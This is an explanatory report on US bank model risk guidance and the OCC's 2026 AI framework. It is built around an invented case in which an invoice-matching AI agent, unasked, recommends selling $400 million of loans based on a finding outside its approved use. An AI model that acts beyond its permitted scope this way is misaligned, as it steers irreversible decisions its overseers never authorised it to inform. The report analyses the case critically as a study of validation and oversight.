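# Acting on AI-Generated Findings Before Independent Review: Model Risk Standards and Validation in High-Stakes Decisions

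## Findings, models and the two kinds of checking

Model risk is the potential for harm from decisions based on model output that is wrong or misused. US bank regulators have had written guidance on it since at least 2011, covering how banks should build, test and control the statistical models behind lending, trading and capital planning. That guidance developed around models with a fixed job, such as rating loan applicants or valuing bonds. It is less suited to AI systems that read documents, write code and run their own analyses, because these systems can also report patterns that nobody asked about. Some of those patterns, if real, would justify moving very large sums. A firm that receives such a report has to decide what to do with it before anyone independent has checked it.

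### An invented case

The following case and its figures are invented. A bank lends to mid-sized businesses and takes their unpaid customer invoices as collateral. It uses an AI agent to reconcile the invoices, which means matching each one to a payment that arrived. The agent has read access to the invoices and the record of incoming payments. Before launch, staff test it on several months of invoices that they have already matched by hand, and it does well.

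A few weeks later, the agent adds a note to its routine output. It reports that borrowers who recently changed payment processor (the company that handles their card and online payments) default far more often than other borrowers, and it recommends that the bank sell these borrowers' loans, which total $400 million. The agent includes a table and suggests, plausibly, that a business short of cash might switch processor to get its money sooner.

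The setting is ordinary. The Financial Stability Oversight Council (FSOC), a body of US financial regulators, took part in a series of meetings with industry in spring 2026. According to FSOC's *AI Roundtable Readout* (2026) for 7 April, participants named back-office operations and corporate credit risk memoranda among their high-value uses of AI. They also reported trouble applying traditional validation to AI that generates text.

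### Models, findings and permitted use

A model here is a quantitative method that uses statistical, economic or financial theory to turn input data into estimates. Definitions differ slightly. The Federal Reserve's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, issued with two other US regulators on 17 April 2026, covers only "complex" methods and excludes simple spreadsheet arithmetic. The older wording, still found in the 2024 *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* from the FDIC, the US bank deposit insurer, has no such restriction.

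A finding is a specific claim about the world that an AI system reports, such as "Borrowers who changed processor default more often", and it is true or false. A model is something a bank can run again on new inputs, and it can perform well or badly. The two are easy to confuse in practice because both appear on the same screen.

According to regulators, model risk arises when a model contains errors or when people use a sound model for the wrong purpose. The FDIC points out that banks do the latter both deliberately, when they apply an existing model to a new product or market, and by accident, when conditions change but the model stays the same.

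To guard against misuse, a firm needs a record of each system's permitted use, meaning the documented tasks, data and actions for which the firm has approved it. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises US national banks, published a framework for its examiners in November 2026, and Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) lists what such a record may contain. ("Super intelligence" is now the US executive branch's term for artificial intelligence.) The list includes what the system is for, what it is not for, who may invoke it, which data it may reach, which actions it may take and when a person has to review or suspend it. The invented agent's record would include matching invoices and reading payment data, but not rating borrowers. The agent's note is therefore an out-of-scope finding, because it concerns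 a question that nobody assigned or approved the system to answer.

The agent also belongs to two categories of AI that the April 2026 guidance leaves outside its scope. PYMNTS's *OCC Gives Bank Examiners a New Playbook for Reviewing AI* (2026) describes generative AI as creating text and other content. Agentic AI carries out tasks over several steps, with tools and some freedom to act; Phelps Dunbar's *Agentic AI* (2025) describes systems that initiate, plan and complete such tasks on their own. Agentic AI is still loosely defined. According to FSOC's *AI Roundtable Readout* (2026), participants at a later industry meeting, on 27 April, asked regulators for a common taxonomy of it.

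An older way to classify these systems is by who takes the final step. In June 2024 Michael Hsu, then acting head of the OCC, described a progression in which AI first supplies inputs to human decisions, then works as a co-pilot, then executes decisions itself. ABA Banking Journal's *Hsu* (2024) quotes him as warning that the consequences of weak controls "increase steeply" as AI moves through these stages. The invented system belongs to both the first and last stages. It acts as an agent when it matches invoices, but on the loan sale it supplies an input, and people at the bank would have to do the selling. The bank's controls for invoice matching may have little effect on how those people treat the note.

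### Validating a model and verifying a finding

Model validation assesses whether a model performs as expected for a stated use and where its limits lie. Verifying a finding means checking whether a particular claim is true. Validating a model does not verify its findings, partly for arithmetical reasons.

Back-testing is a standard validation technique in which validators compare a model's forecasts with what later happened, over a period that the developers did not use to build it. The FDIC writes, "The purpose is to test the model, not individual forecast values." Suppose, with invented numbers, that a credit model covers 10,000 loans and forecasts 200 defaults in the coming year. The forecast includes 15 defaults among 300 borrowers with an unusually high predicted default rate of 5%, and 185 among the other 9,700. If borrowers default independently, the total has a standard deviation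 of about 14, so a validator who uses the customary 95% range would accept any total from roughly 173 to 227.

Suppose the claim about the 300 borrowers is false, and they default at 2%, about the same rate as everyone else. The group then produces 6 defaults instead of the 15 the model predicted. The expected total falls from 200 to 191, well inside the range. The model will probably pass its test even though the claim that these 300 borrowers are far riskier is wrong.

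A careful validator would test some subgroups too. But a loan book has far more possible subgroups than anyone can test, and nobody can schedule a test for a claim that a system has not yet made.

Verifying the invented finding would be quite different. Someone in loan servicing could use the bank's own repayment ledger to compare missed payments among borrowers who changed processor and those who didn't. This requires no judgment about how the agent works. The check might also show that the reconciliation itself produced the apparent defaults. Payments through a new processor may arrive under new reference numbers, and an agent that fails to match them could record them as missed.

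The agent's note makes three claims: that these borrowers have defaulted more often so far, that they will continue to do so, and that the bank would do better to sell the loans at the price on offer than to keep them. Checking the ledger, however, can test only the first. A bank that confirmed it and then sold the loans would still be relying on two claims that nobody had checked.

Official usage does not distinguish "validation" from "verification". In its 2011 letter, the Federal Reserve defined validation as the activities "intended to verify" that models perform as expected, so a banker who says that the risk department has "verified the model" is using the regulators' language. In this report, "verification" refers only to checking findings.

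Since a firm can do either kind of check without the other, there are four possible situations:

| | Somebody has verified the finding | Nobody has verified the finding |
|---|---|---|
| **System validated for this use** | A credit model validated for small-business loans rates restaurants as riskier than last year. An analyst outside the modelling team looks at repayments since the forecast and finds that restaurants did fall behind. | The same model gives the same rating, and the bank tightens its lending to restaurants that afternoon. |
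| **System not validated for this use** | A chatbot that nobody at the firm has tested flags a supplier for billing twice. A clerk pulls both invoices and the delivery records and finds a single delivery. | The same chatbot reads a folder of customer complaints and reports that staff at one branch are forging signatures. Nobody opens the folder. |

In the double-billing example, the firm can justifiably ask for its money back because its evidence is the paperwork, although doing so may look improper to anyone trained on model governance. The chatbot only showed the clerk where to look. Whether it is good at spotting double billing in general is still unknown, since one correct finding is weak evidence.

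Banks routinely act on a validated model without verifying its individual outputs. A lender with a good scorecard does this with every application, which is reasonable because each loan is small, the errors partly cancel over thousands of loans, and validation measures that kind of average performance. A single $400 million sale is different because, if the one claim behind it is false, there are no other sales to offset the loss.

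The invented case belongs in the bottom right of the table, with the forged signatures, because nobody has checked the note and the agent has never been validated for estimating which borrowers will default. Validation always applies to a stated use, and the bank's staff tested the agent before launch only on invoice matching. The case could easily be misplaced in the top right, with the restaurant lending, because someone at the bank can truthfully say that the system passed its tests.

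Even the original test may become outdated. Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026) notes the OCC's concern that validating a system once may not be enough if its outputs vary from run to run, or if a vendor's update or a changed prompt alters its behaviour. For example, an agent that matched invoices well when tested in March may behave so differently by June that the test no longer applies.

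### Who checks in a large firm

Large banks usually divide the checking among three groups. The first group is the people who build, own and use a model. The FDIC holds business units generally responsible for the model risk in their strategies, and expects a model's owner to make sure it has been validated and approved. People in this first group know the business best and are often the quickest to notice an odd result.

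Users also have a stake in the outcome. The FDIC observes that their challenges tend to be one-sided, because people are less likely to question an outcome that benefits them. In the invented case, a loan manager whose bonus depends on keeping defaults low might welcome the agent's note. A colleague who earns fees from the same borrowers might check it line by line, but neither reaction would be much evidence of whether the note is right.

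An independent risk function forms the second line. Its staff carry out or oversee validation, set limits on how models may be used and can restrict a model that causes concern. Regulators want this group to provide "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by people with the expertise, independence and standing to get a model or a decision changed. Standing is the easiest of these to neglect, and a validator without it can document a flaw but cannot stop the sale.

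Internal audit, the third line, examines whether the other two groups follow a sound process. Auditors check whether validations happen on time, whether the list of models is complete, and whether limits on use have any effect. Under both the 2011 and the 2026 guidance, audit should generally not repeat the validation work. The FDIC adds that audit staff who do perform some validation should not take part in assessing the overall framework, since they would be assessing their own work.

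These duties mostly apply to models and processes, which leaves a gap in the invented case. The operations team can correctly confirm that the agent matches invoices properly, the risk function that the agent's validation is up to date, and the auditors that the paperwork is in order, all without anyone opening the repayment ledger. A firm can assign that job to someone, and many credit departments would do it unprompted, but having the three groups in place does not ensure that it gets done.

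The reviewer has to be independent of both the finding and the model. Independent review means a check by people or methods that did not produce the finding and do not share its data, incentives or likely errors. A second copy of the same agent checking the same payment records would not qualify, because it would share the first copy's data and could easily make the same mistake about unmatched payments.

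### What a finding can lead to

How much checking the note needs depends on what the bank plans to do with it. The mildest response is to investigate further by pulling the loan files, comparing them with the ledger, and perhaps phoning a few borrowers to ask why they switched. This commits the bank to very little, and an unverified finding is a good enough reason to do it, since most checks begin with something unverified.

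The bank might also take a reversible precaution, such as putting the affected borrowers on a watch list or holding off on new lending to them for 30 days while the inquiry runs. If the finding turns out to be false, the bank lifts the hold.

Selling the loans is hard to undo. Once the sale closes, another lender owns the debts and deals with the borrowers. The bank could buy the loans back only if the new owner wanted to sell, and at the new owner's price.

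These responses overlap in practice. A hold on new lending is reversible for the bank, but a borrower who was counting on the money to meet payroll may not recover from it. Worse, if the borrower defaults because the bank cut off its credit, the default will appear in the data as further support for the agent's claim. Before calling a precaution reversible, someone should therefore ask how it affects the people subject to it, and for how long.

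According to Morrison Foerster's summary, the OCC's framework also includes reversibility, along with customer and financial impact, among the factors a bank may weigh when it classifies an AI use by risk. The OCC (2026) notes, for example, that a simple rules-based agent with authority to start transactions could present greater risk than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with internal drafting. The same reasoning applies to findings. The agent's note about payment processors poses a modest risk when an analyst only uses it as a reason to check the ledger, but the same note poses a very large risk when it is the sole ground for a $400 million sale.

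## What US model risk guidance asks before a model is used

On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC jointly issued the main US guidance on when a bank's model is ready for use. The Federal Reserve calls it SR 26-2 (SR stands for "Supervision and Regulation"), and the OCC calls it Bulletin 2026-13. It replaced SR 11-7, which the Federal Reserve and the OCC issued in April 2011 and the FDIC adopted with small changes in 2017, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026).

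The agencies cut the text from 21 pages to about 12, mostly by removing detail on how banks should organise and carry out validation. The new guidance covers the bank's ordinary credit models but not agents like the hypothetical one. The people who must decide what to do with the agent's note will probably start from habits they learned under SR 11-7.

### Which methods count as models

The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) adds the word "complex" to SR 11-7's definition of a model and drops mathematical theories from the kinds of theory a model can apply. It also excludes deterministic rule-based software with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind it. A rule that blocks new credit to any borrower 60 days behind on payments is therefore not a model. A regression that estimates each borrower's chance of falling 60 days behind probably is, but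 the agencies do not define "complex", so a bank could argue that a regression with only two inputs is too simple to count.

SR 11-7 also divided a model into inputs, processing, and a reporting component that turns estimates into information for the business. A validator who followed it would examine the report that managers read as well as the mathematics. The 2026 definition has no such breakdown.

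The regulators' emphasis has shifted, as their treatment of spreadsheets shows. In 2011 they warned that spreadsheets and other user-built tools are "particularly prone to model risk". In 2026 they gave spreadsheet arithmetic as an example of what is not a model. The two statements are compatible, since a complex statistical model still counts if it runs in a spreadsheet, but someone has to inspect the file to tell whether it contains one. According to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell's memo *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), the agencies appear to have narrowed the definition of a model so that fewer systems fall under the guidance.

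### Which models matter most

Under the 2026 text, how much effort a bank should devote to a model depends on the model's materiality, which combines exposure and purpose. Exposure is how much the model's output matters to business decisions. A bank can measure it, for instance, by the size of the loan portfolio the model affects. Assessing purpose takes judgment, and the agencies generally regard a model as riskier if a bank uses it to meet regulatory requirements or to manage its financial risks.

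If a bank uses the same credit scorecard for a $5 million pilot scheme and a $3 billion loan book, the exposure is 600 times greater in the second use. There is no formula for combining exposure with purpose, and a high rating on either can be enough to call for closer oversight. If a model is immaterial on both counts, the bank may do little more than list it and monitor its performance and any conditions that would make it material.

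The agencies distinguish materiality from what they call inherent risk, which comes from the model's complexity, its assumptions, the quality of its inputs and any gaps in its data. Overall model risk combines the two. A crude model that affects nothing important doesn't need scrutiny, and perhaps neither does a very simple one that affects a lot.

SR 11-7 already contained most of these ideas. It listed complexity, uncertain inputs, broad use and large potential impact as factors that increase model risk. But as Sullivan & Cromwell point out, it offered no framework for assessing materiality.

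Under the new framework, a model's exposure depends on the decisions people base on its output. Exposure can therefore change overnight, without any change to the model, when someone proposes a large sale because of a single finding. A bank that reviews its materiality ratings every quarter could easily complete that sale before the next review.

### What a validator does

Both texts divide validation into the same three parts. A hypothetical model, for example, might estimate the chance that a small business will default on a loan within twelve months, based on the business's debts, cash flow, age and record of late payments.

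The validator first assesses conceptual soundness: whether the developers designed the model sensibly and have evidence for their choices. For example, the validator asks why they used cash flow instead of profit, and whether the loans in their data resemble those the bank now makes. A model built on loans to shops and restaurants may do badly on trucking firms, whose costs move with the price of fuel.

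SR 11-7 recommended sensitivity analysis at this stage. The validator might reduce a borrower's cash flow by 1% and see how the estimate changes. A move from 4% to 4.1% would be reassuring, but a jump to 9% would suggest the model is unstable. The validator would then change several inputs at once, because some problems appear only that way, and try extreme values to find where the model fails.

The agencies now cover all this in a short paragraph. They add that theory may be a poor guide to some models, and that it could be more practical to use interpretability measures (estimates of how much each input contributed to an output) or to compare their results with another model's. This especially helps with machine-learning models, because their developers often have no theory of default for a validator to examine.

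Outcomes analysis compares the model's estimates with what happened. A model can pass one such comparison and fail another. Suppose the credit model sorts 3,000 borrowers into three equal groups and forecasts 10 defaults in the safest group, 30 in the middle and 60 in the riskiest. A year later the bank counts 20, 60 and 120. The model ranked the groups correctly but forecast only half the defaults in each. That would be good enough for deciding which borrowers to telephone first, but a bank that used the forecasts to set interest rates would have undercharged everybody.

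The validator then has to explain the miss. SR 11-7 named the main possible causes: the developers left out an important factor, they got the form of the model wrong, or the difference was chance. If borrowers defaulted independently, chance would almost never double the total. But many businesses fail together in a recession, so the validator would want to know what happened to the economy that year before concluding that the developers made a mistake.

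A twelve-month forecast can't be checked until twelve months have passed, so before launch a validator can test the model only on past data. The developers may have set aside some borrowers for testing, but if those borrowers come from the same years as the rest of the data, they faced the same economic conditions. SR 11-7 said that testing on them was no substitute for back-testing on a separate period. It also recommended early-warning measures, which for this model might include the share of new borrowers who miss their second payment.

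Ongoing monitoring begins once the bank starts using the model. Staff check that the data still arrive correctly and that nobody has altered the code without permission. They also compare the model's estimates with an outside benchmark, such as data from a credit bureau. SR 11-7 warned against taking too much comfort from a match. Two models trained on similar data can produce the same error.

Staff can also learn from overrides, cases where a loan officer rejects the model's answer. If officers regularly approve borrowers the model would have turned down, and those borrowers repay, the officers probably have information that the model lacks. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), another law firm's comparison, lists override analysis, early-warning measures and code checks among the procedures that the agencies no longer discuss in detail. Banks may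 still use these procedures.

### Using a model before validation is complete

The rule on timing is one sentence long: "Validation generally occurs prior to a model's first use." The agencies then allow that certain circumstances may require a bank to use a model before validation is complete, and their only example is "an urgent business need". In such cases they describe sound practice as:

- paying greater attention to the model's limitations when deciding whether to use it at all;
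- telling the relevant stakeholders about those limitations;
- choosing suitable controls, such as limits on the model's use or closer monitoring of its performance.

For example, after a flood a bank might want to offer emergency loans within days, using a credit model that nobody has validated for businesses with flood damage. It could warn its credit committee that the model was built without data from disasters, cap each loan at $50,000 and check every week for missed payments. If the model turned out to be bad, the bank would find out after making a limited number of small loans.

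SR 11-7 also allowed early use, but set more specific conditions. The amount of validation a bank did before first use was to depend on the risk of that use. If validators found significant deficiencies, the bank was to keep the model out of use, or allow it only "under very tight constraints", until the deficiencies were fixed. If they were too severe to fix, the bank was to reject the model.

Under a separate clause, a bank that could not do the necessary validation before using a model, for lack of data or another reason, was to document that fact, report it to users and senior management, and compensate with other controls. SR 11-7 applied this particularly to new models and to existing models in new applications. It also let control staff grant temporary exceptions to normal validation, subject to safeguards such as limits on use and timelines for finishing the work.

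The old and new guidance differ most in what happens after a bank starts using a model. The new text does not mention deadlines, which the old text named as a safeguard. The agencies also do not say in the new text who decides that a need is urgent. An impatient business line could exploit both omissions, and banks will have to write their own rules to address them. KPMG advises banks to build formal governance for provisional model use and other exceptions.

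The exception does not seem to justify the invented bank selling the loans, even if a buyer's offer expires on Friday, which might well count as urgent. The exception concerns a model whose validation is incomplete, and even after finishing the validation, the bank would not know whether these particular borrowers default more often.

The suggested controls, limits and monitoring, are also a poor fit for the $400 million loan sale. They work well for the flood loans because the bank makes many small decisions and can stop when results disappoint. Once the bank has sold the $400 million of loans, it can only learn from closer monitoring that the sale was a mistake. Limiting the first sale to, say, $20 million would help, but the bank would learn little from it by Friday because defaults take months to appear.

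Neither text requires a bank to verify an individual output before acting on it. The closest they come is general advice to supplement a model's output with other analysis and information. In the invented case, the comparison with the repayment ledger would follow that advice, and someone could probably finish it before the offer expired.

### Who is able to challenge a model

Both texts set three conditions for effective challenge. SR 11-7 called them incentives, competence and influence. The 2026 text replaces competence with expertise and influence with organisational standing, which changes little. The more important change is from incentives to "sufficient independence to maintain objectivity". SR 11-7 treated separation from the development team as one way to give validators the right incentives, along with pay and company culture. Validators in a separate department can still have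 the wrong incentives, for example if they earn a bonus when models launch on time.

SR 11-7 also suggested judging validators' influence by looking for cases in which the bank changed a model, or its use of one, because of their work. This remains a good test, because if a validation team cannot name a model it has delayed or altered, either the developers are exceptionally good or the team is being ignored.

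The most debated sentence in the new text says that the quality of validation "depends on the rigor and effectiveness of the review rather than on organizational structure". Orrick calls this a notable shift from the older text's attention to reporting lines, pay and explicit authority to challenge developers. In ProSight's *How SR 26-2 Changes the Model Risk Playbook*, the model risk consultant Kevin Oden takes a similar view and adds that a bank can defend using outside validators if they have the expertise and authority to challenge a model's owners.

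The shift is smaller than it looks. Regulators already wrote in 2011 that independence "is not an end in itself" and should be judged by actions and outcomes. They also accepted that developers and users might be the best people to do some validation work, provided that an independent party reviewed it critically. The 2026 text keeps independence and standing as conditions of effective challenge.

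Still, an examiner can check a reporting line quickly but has to read the validation itself to judge its rigour. A rigorous reviewer also needs enough authority to get the findings acted on. At the invented bank, the person best placed to compare the agent's note with the ledger may be a junior employee in loan servicing who has the expertise but no power to delay a sale. Someone more senior would have to take up the result and insist that the bank act on it.

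### Other changes

The agencies shortened many other clauses. The table compares some that affect what a bank knows about a model before relying on it.

| | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| **Review after launch** | Banks should review each model at least once a year, though the review may simply confirm earlier work. | Frequency depends on the model, with no fixed interval. |
| **Reports to decision-makers** | Reports should be clear to people who are not modellers. A range of estimates helps to show how accurate and stable a model is. | Users benefit from understanding and communicating a model's limitations. |
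| **Inventory of models** | The list should include each model's purpose, restrictions on use, validation dates and the period for which the bank expects it to remain valid. | The list should hold enough information for the bank to understand its model risks. |
| **Board of directors** | The board or its delegates should approve policies on model risk and review them every year. | Roles and accountability should be clear. The text assigns no duties to the board. |
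| **Models from vendors** | Banks should obtain test results and evidence of how the vendor developed the model, and plan for the vendor's withdrawal. | Banks should understand the model and monitor its results. The text does not mention plans for a vendor's withdrawal. |

The deleted passage about ranges may be the most useful one for a surprising finding. The hypothetical agent reported, with a supporting table, that borrowers who changed payment processor default "far more often". If its note had given a range whose low end was close to the default rate of other borrowers, the loan manager might have been less eager to sell.

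### Legal force

The agencies state that SR 26-2 "does not set forth enforceable standards or prescriptive requirements", and that banks will therefore face no supervisory criticism for non-compliance. The FDIC's covering letter, *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026), is slightly more cautious, stating that non-compliance "alone" will not lead to criticism. This qualification is consistent with a footnote in the guidance, where the agencies reserve the right to act against violations of law and "unsafe or unsound practices stemming from insufficient management of model risk".

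Skipping validation therefore does not expose a bank to criticism for departing from the guidance, but the bank can still face consequences for acting recklessly. If the invented bank sold $400 million of loans on the basis of one unchecked note and lost heavily, its examiners could object to the sale without citing SR 26-2.

The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banking organisations with more than $30 billion in assets, though it may also be relevant to smaller ones that have many complex models or do business outside traditional community banking. The Federal Reserve's *Guidance on Model Risk Management* (SR 11-7, 2011) covered every bank the Federal Reserve supervised, and each was to apply it as appropriate to its size and use of models.

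An asset threshold is a rough guide to the stakes of a single decision. A bank with $10 billion in assets falls well below the threshold, yet a $400 million sale would involve 4% of its assets. Its managers would have to recognise for themselves that the decision deserved a large bank's level of care.

In 2019 Senator Thom Tillis asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, whether SR 11-7 was a "rule" under the Congressional Review Act. This 1996 law requires agencies to submit new rules to Congress before they take effect. The Federal Reserve had not submitted SR 11-7, and it told the GAO that letters of this kind are not binding.

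GAO's *Board of Governors of the Federal Reserve System* (2019) concluded that SR 11-7 was nonetheless a rule under the Congressional Review Act. The Act broadly defines a rule as an agency statement with future effect that implements, interprets or prescribes law or policy. SR 11-7 met that definition because it came from an agency, set expectations for banks' future conduct and rested on the agency's power to supervise them. The Act exempts procedural rules that do not substantially affect parties outside the agency, but GAO found that the exemption did not apply because SR 11-7 could lead banks to change their internal operations.

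The decision did not make SR 11-7 binding. The GAO called it a "non-binding guidance document" and held that its non-binding status made no difference under the Act. The American Banker opinion column *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* therefore overstates the decision in claiming that the GAO found the text to carry "full supervisory expectation regardless of its label".

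The decision did affect the power of Congress. The Department of Transportation (2025) explains that when a member of Congress places such a decision in the Congressional Record, the parliamentarians treat this as if the agency had submitted the rule, and the period for congressional action begins. ABA Banking Journal's *GAO* (2019) reported that Congress would then have 60 legislative days to overturn the guidance. SR 11-7 nevertheless stayed in place until the agencies replaced it in 2026.

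The GAO's reasoning might apply to SR 26-2, since it is also an agency statement about future practice. But a substantial effect on banks would be harder to show, because the agencies have promised not to criticise banks that depart from the guidance.

### Arguments for and against the lighter text

Supporters of the change point to how people used the old guidance, SR 11-7. According to Orrick, industry feedback and OCC comments indicated that people were applying it more prescriptively than regulators had intended, especially at community banks. The OCC had already tried to correct this by telling community banks in a 2025 bulletin that its guidance did not require them to validate models every year.

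A fixed cycle can waste validators' time. In a hypothetical team, ten validators who each work 46 weeks a year have 460 weeks in total, or 2.3 weeks for each of 200 models if they divide the time equally. If 120 of those models are immaterial and need only two days each, they take 48 weeks, which leaves just over five weeks for each of the other 80. This gain depends on classifying the models correctly, and people who want a model to escape scrutiny will often have a say in its classification.

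In September 2026 the agencies took a similarly light approach in proposed guidance on the outside firms that banks rely on. Mondaq's *Federal Financial Agencies Shift Third Party Risk Management* reports that the agencies believed banks had frequently mistaken the examples in the previous version for requirements.

Critics worry about what will replace the missing detail. KDOA (2026), Oden's consultancy, argues that the new text gives banks room to fit their controls to their risks but "removes the cover of a checklist", so each choice needs a reason that can withstand examination. KDOA sells help with this problem, which is a reason to discount its advice a little, but the point is sound and also applies inside a bank. A validator who wants to delay a launch can no longer show an impatient executive the relevant paragraph of SR 11-7 and has to win the argument on its merits, probably against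 someone more senior.

The American Banker column agrees that the old framework fitted AI badly, but objects to removing it without a replacement. It says that before the 2008 financial crisis, banks relied on models that underestimated how badly assets could fall together, and that too few people challenged those models. This is a good argument for independent challenge, but a weaker one for the detailed provisions of SR 11-7. Regulators issued those provisions in 2011, after the crisis, and they did not prevent JPMorgan's large trading losses in 2012.

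The evidence for the other side is no stronger. Orrick mentions "substantial compliance investment" under the old guidance without giving a figure, and an expensive validation may still have been worth the money. Banks could produce better evidence by recording every model they put into use before finishing validation, the reason they gave, and the date they finished validating it. If most of those validations finish within a few months, the lack of a deadline will have done little harm, but if many never finish, the urgent-use exception will have become a way to avoid validation.

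## Rules for generative and agentic AI

In footnote 3 of SR 26-2, the three US agencies leave generative and agentic AI out of their guidance because such models are "novel and rapidly evolving", as quoted in the American Banker column. Banks still have to control these systems, and Steptoe notes that the agencies expect a bank's existing risk management and governance to inform how it does so.

The guidance still covers other kinds of AI, as the OCC has since confirmed. SR 26-2 therefore applies to a neural network that a bank trains to predict defaults, but not to a chatbot used to identify weak borrowers from the same files, even though the chatbot is probably harder to validate.

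### Reactions to the exclusion

The American Bankers Association, which lobbies for the industry, welcomed the new guidance. The American Banker column objects that bankers must now sort out AI, and agentic AI especially, for themselves. It cites a report by MIT and the reinsurance broker Gallagher Re, which found that US lawsuits related to generative AI grew by 978% between 2021 and 2025. That growth started from a small base, since few firms used generative AI in 2021. The column's more useful point is that standard insurance policies leave significant gaps in cover, so a bank may have to bear the loss from such a lawsuit itself.

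The agencies withdrew other guidance along with SR 11-7. The OCC (2026) rescinded its handbook booklet on model risk and its 1997 examination guidance on credit-scoring models. According to Sullivan & Cromwell, the agencies also replaced a 2021 statement on models that banks use to detect money laundering. Few of these texts contained much guidance on chatbots, but SR 11-7 defined a model so broadly that an examiner could at least have tried to apply it to one.

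There is a reasonable case for waiting, since detailed rules for a fast-changing technology may soon be outdated. The agencies planned to collect evidence first. In May 2026, Orrick (2026) reported that they intended to issue a request for information, a formal call for public comment, on banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic models. The request does not seem to have appeared by mid-November, as Steptoe's 16 November summary of the regulatory background lists the April guidance and a framework from state regulators but not the request.

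All three federal agencies had started asking about banks' AI controls anyway, according to an October Reuters report cited in *OCC's AI Examiner Framework* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Crowell & Moring. In May, New York's Department of Financial Services had advised that safe programming may include extra testing, validation and human oversight of AI-written code before a firm puts it into service. In September, the Conference of State Bank Supervisors gave state examiners their own framework.

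### The OCC's framework for examiners

On 4 November 2026, the OCC became the first federal bank regulator to release a framework specifically for AI, according to Mayer Brown's *The OCC's Supervisory Framework For "Super Intelligence"* (2026). The OCC's announcement, *Super Intelligence* (Bulletin 2026-54, 2026), describes the framework as support for examiners who evaluate banks' everyday use of AI. Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026) explains that the bulletin covers national banks, federal savings associations, and the federal branches and agencies of foreign banks.

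The main principle of the OCC's framework is that a bank's controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of an AI failure grow. Mayer Brown notes that the wording is permissive, since the OCC mostly describes what a bank "may" document or "could" consider. The OCC intends to update the framework regularly.

The OCC divides the subject into sixteen components, which it groups under six pillars. For the invented agent that matches invoices, an examiner might use the pillars to ask:

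- **Purpose:** What has the bank approved the agent to do?
- **Risk:** What would happen if its output were wrong?
- **Control:** What prevents it from doing something harmful or unauthorised? This pillar takes in human oversight, model risk management, data governance, privacy, legal compliance and cybersecurity.
- **Oversight:** Who watches the agent, and which executive answers for it?
- **Resilience:** If it fails, can the bank contain the damage and keep matching invoices?
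- **Assurance:** What evidence shows that the controls still work? Here the examiner would look at testing, record-keeping, vendors and internal audit.

National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems* advises banks to keep enough evidence to reconstruct important outputs, including the inputs, the sources, the agent's use of tools and any changes to the system. With such a record for the agent's note about payment processors, someone in loan servicing could see which payments the agent had counted as missed and look for them in the ledger. Without it, they could still check whether the pattern exists, but might never learn how the agent arrived at it.

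Many banks will buy an agent from a vendor instead of building one. According to the same article, the OCC holds that a bank generally remains accountable for the risks when it outsources. The vendor may have built the agent on another company's AI model, so the bank may depend on a firm it has no contract with. If that firm changes the model, the bank may notice only when the agent starts producing different results.

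### The four tiers

The OCC also offers a way to sort AI uses into four tiers. Steptoe lists seven factors: the consequences of a decision, its reversibility, the impact on customers or finances, the system's autonomy, the sensitivity of its data, whether people can explain its output, and its provenance, which includes whether the bank or a vendor built it. Crowell & Moring reproduces the tiers with the OCC's examples, which are shortened here.

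| Tier | Typical profile | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| **1: Critical** | Acts directly, with full or partial autonomy. People can reverse little or nothing. High financial or customer impact. | Autonomous payments, real-time credit decisions, releasing payments held for suspected fraud, market access |
| **2: High** | Acts directly while people monitor it, or gives advice that weighs heavily in a decision. Moderate to high impact. | AI-assisted underwriting, messages that an agent sends to customers, handling money-laundering alerts, code that changes internal systems or access to data |
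| **3: Moderate** | Supports decisions, and a person must approve the output. Reversible, with limited sensitive data. | Summarising documents for credit memos, agent-assisted research |
| **4: Low** | Takes no direct action and sees no customer or financial data. People control it fully. | Internal productivity tools, general coding help, answering employees' questions |

There is no compulsory scoring formula, and the OCC attaches no fixed set of controls to any tier. Two sensible examiners could therefore put the same system in different tiers. The seven factors can also conflict, and a bank that wants a low rating will emphasise the ones that support it.

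The invented agent is hard to place in a single tier. It reads customers' payment records, so it cannot belong in Tier 4. If a clerk approves each match before it enters the accounts, Tier 3 seems about right. But once managers treat the agent's note as grounds for selling $400 million of loans, its advice weighs heavily in a decision, which is a Tier 2 characteristic. The sale would also be irreversible and have a high financial impact, as in Tier 1, but the agent cannot carry it out.

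This use of the note probably fits best in Tier 2. But according to Morrison Foerster, the OCC suggests that banks assess each use before deployment and again after material changes. As with a model's materiality, the proposed sale raises the stakes without changing the agent, so a new assessment would depend on someone recognising the sale itself as a material change.

A Tier 3 system can affect a large decision even when everybody uses it as intended. For example, an AI summary of a borrower's accounts may leave out a lawsuit, and a credit committee that reads only the summary may then approve a $50 million loan. The OCC's assumption for this tier is that a person checks the output first, but that check can catch the omission only if the person opens the accounts.

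### Why one validation may not be enough

The OCC writes that uses with higher consequences "may warrant" more independent validation, but it sets no minimum for ordinary uses, so "more" has no baseline. Morrison Foerster reports that some model risk management principles may still be instructive for generative and agentic AI. A bank may adapt the scope, frequency and independence of validation to the consequences of failure, how fast the system changes, and how much its outputs vary.

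When an AI system's outputs vary, a validator who runs a test only once can easily miss an error. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agent makes a serious error in 5% of runs, even when given the same files and the same request. A single run then has a 95% chance of looking fine. The validator needs 59 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing the error at least once, because the chance of missing it in every run is 0.95^59, or just under 5%.

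Even a long series of clean runs leaves some doubt about an agent's reliability. When an agent completes *n* independent runs without an error, the usual 95% upper limit on its error rate is about 3/*n*. After 100 clean runs, the true rate could still be about 3%. At that rate, a bank that ran the agent once each working day, 250 days a year, would expect seven or eight errors annually. The bank can tolerate that many mismatched invoices, but it would need far more testing if each error could trigger a payment.

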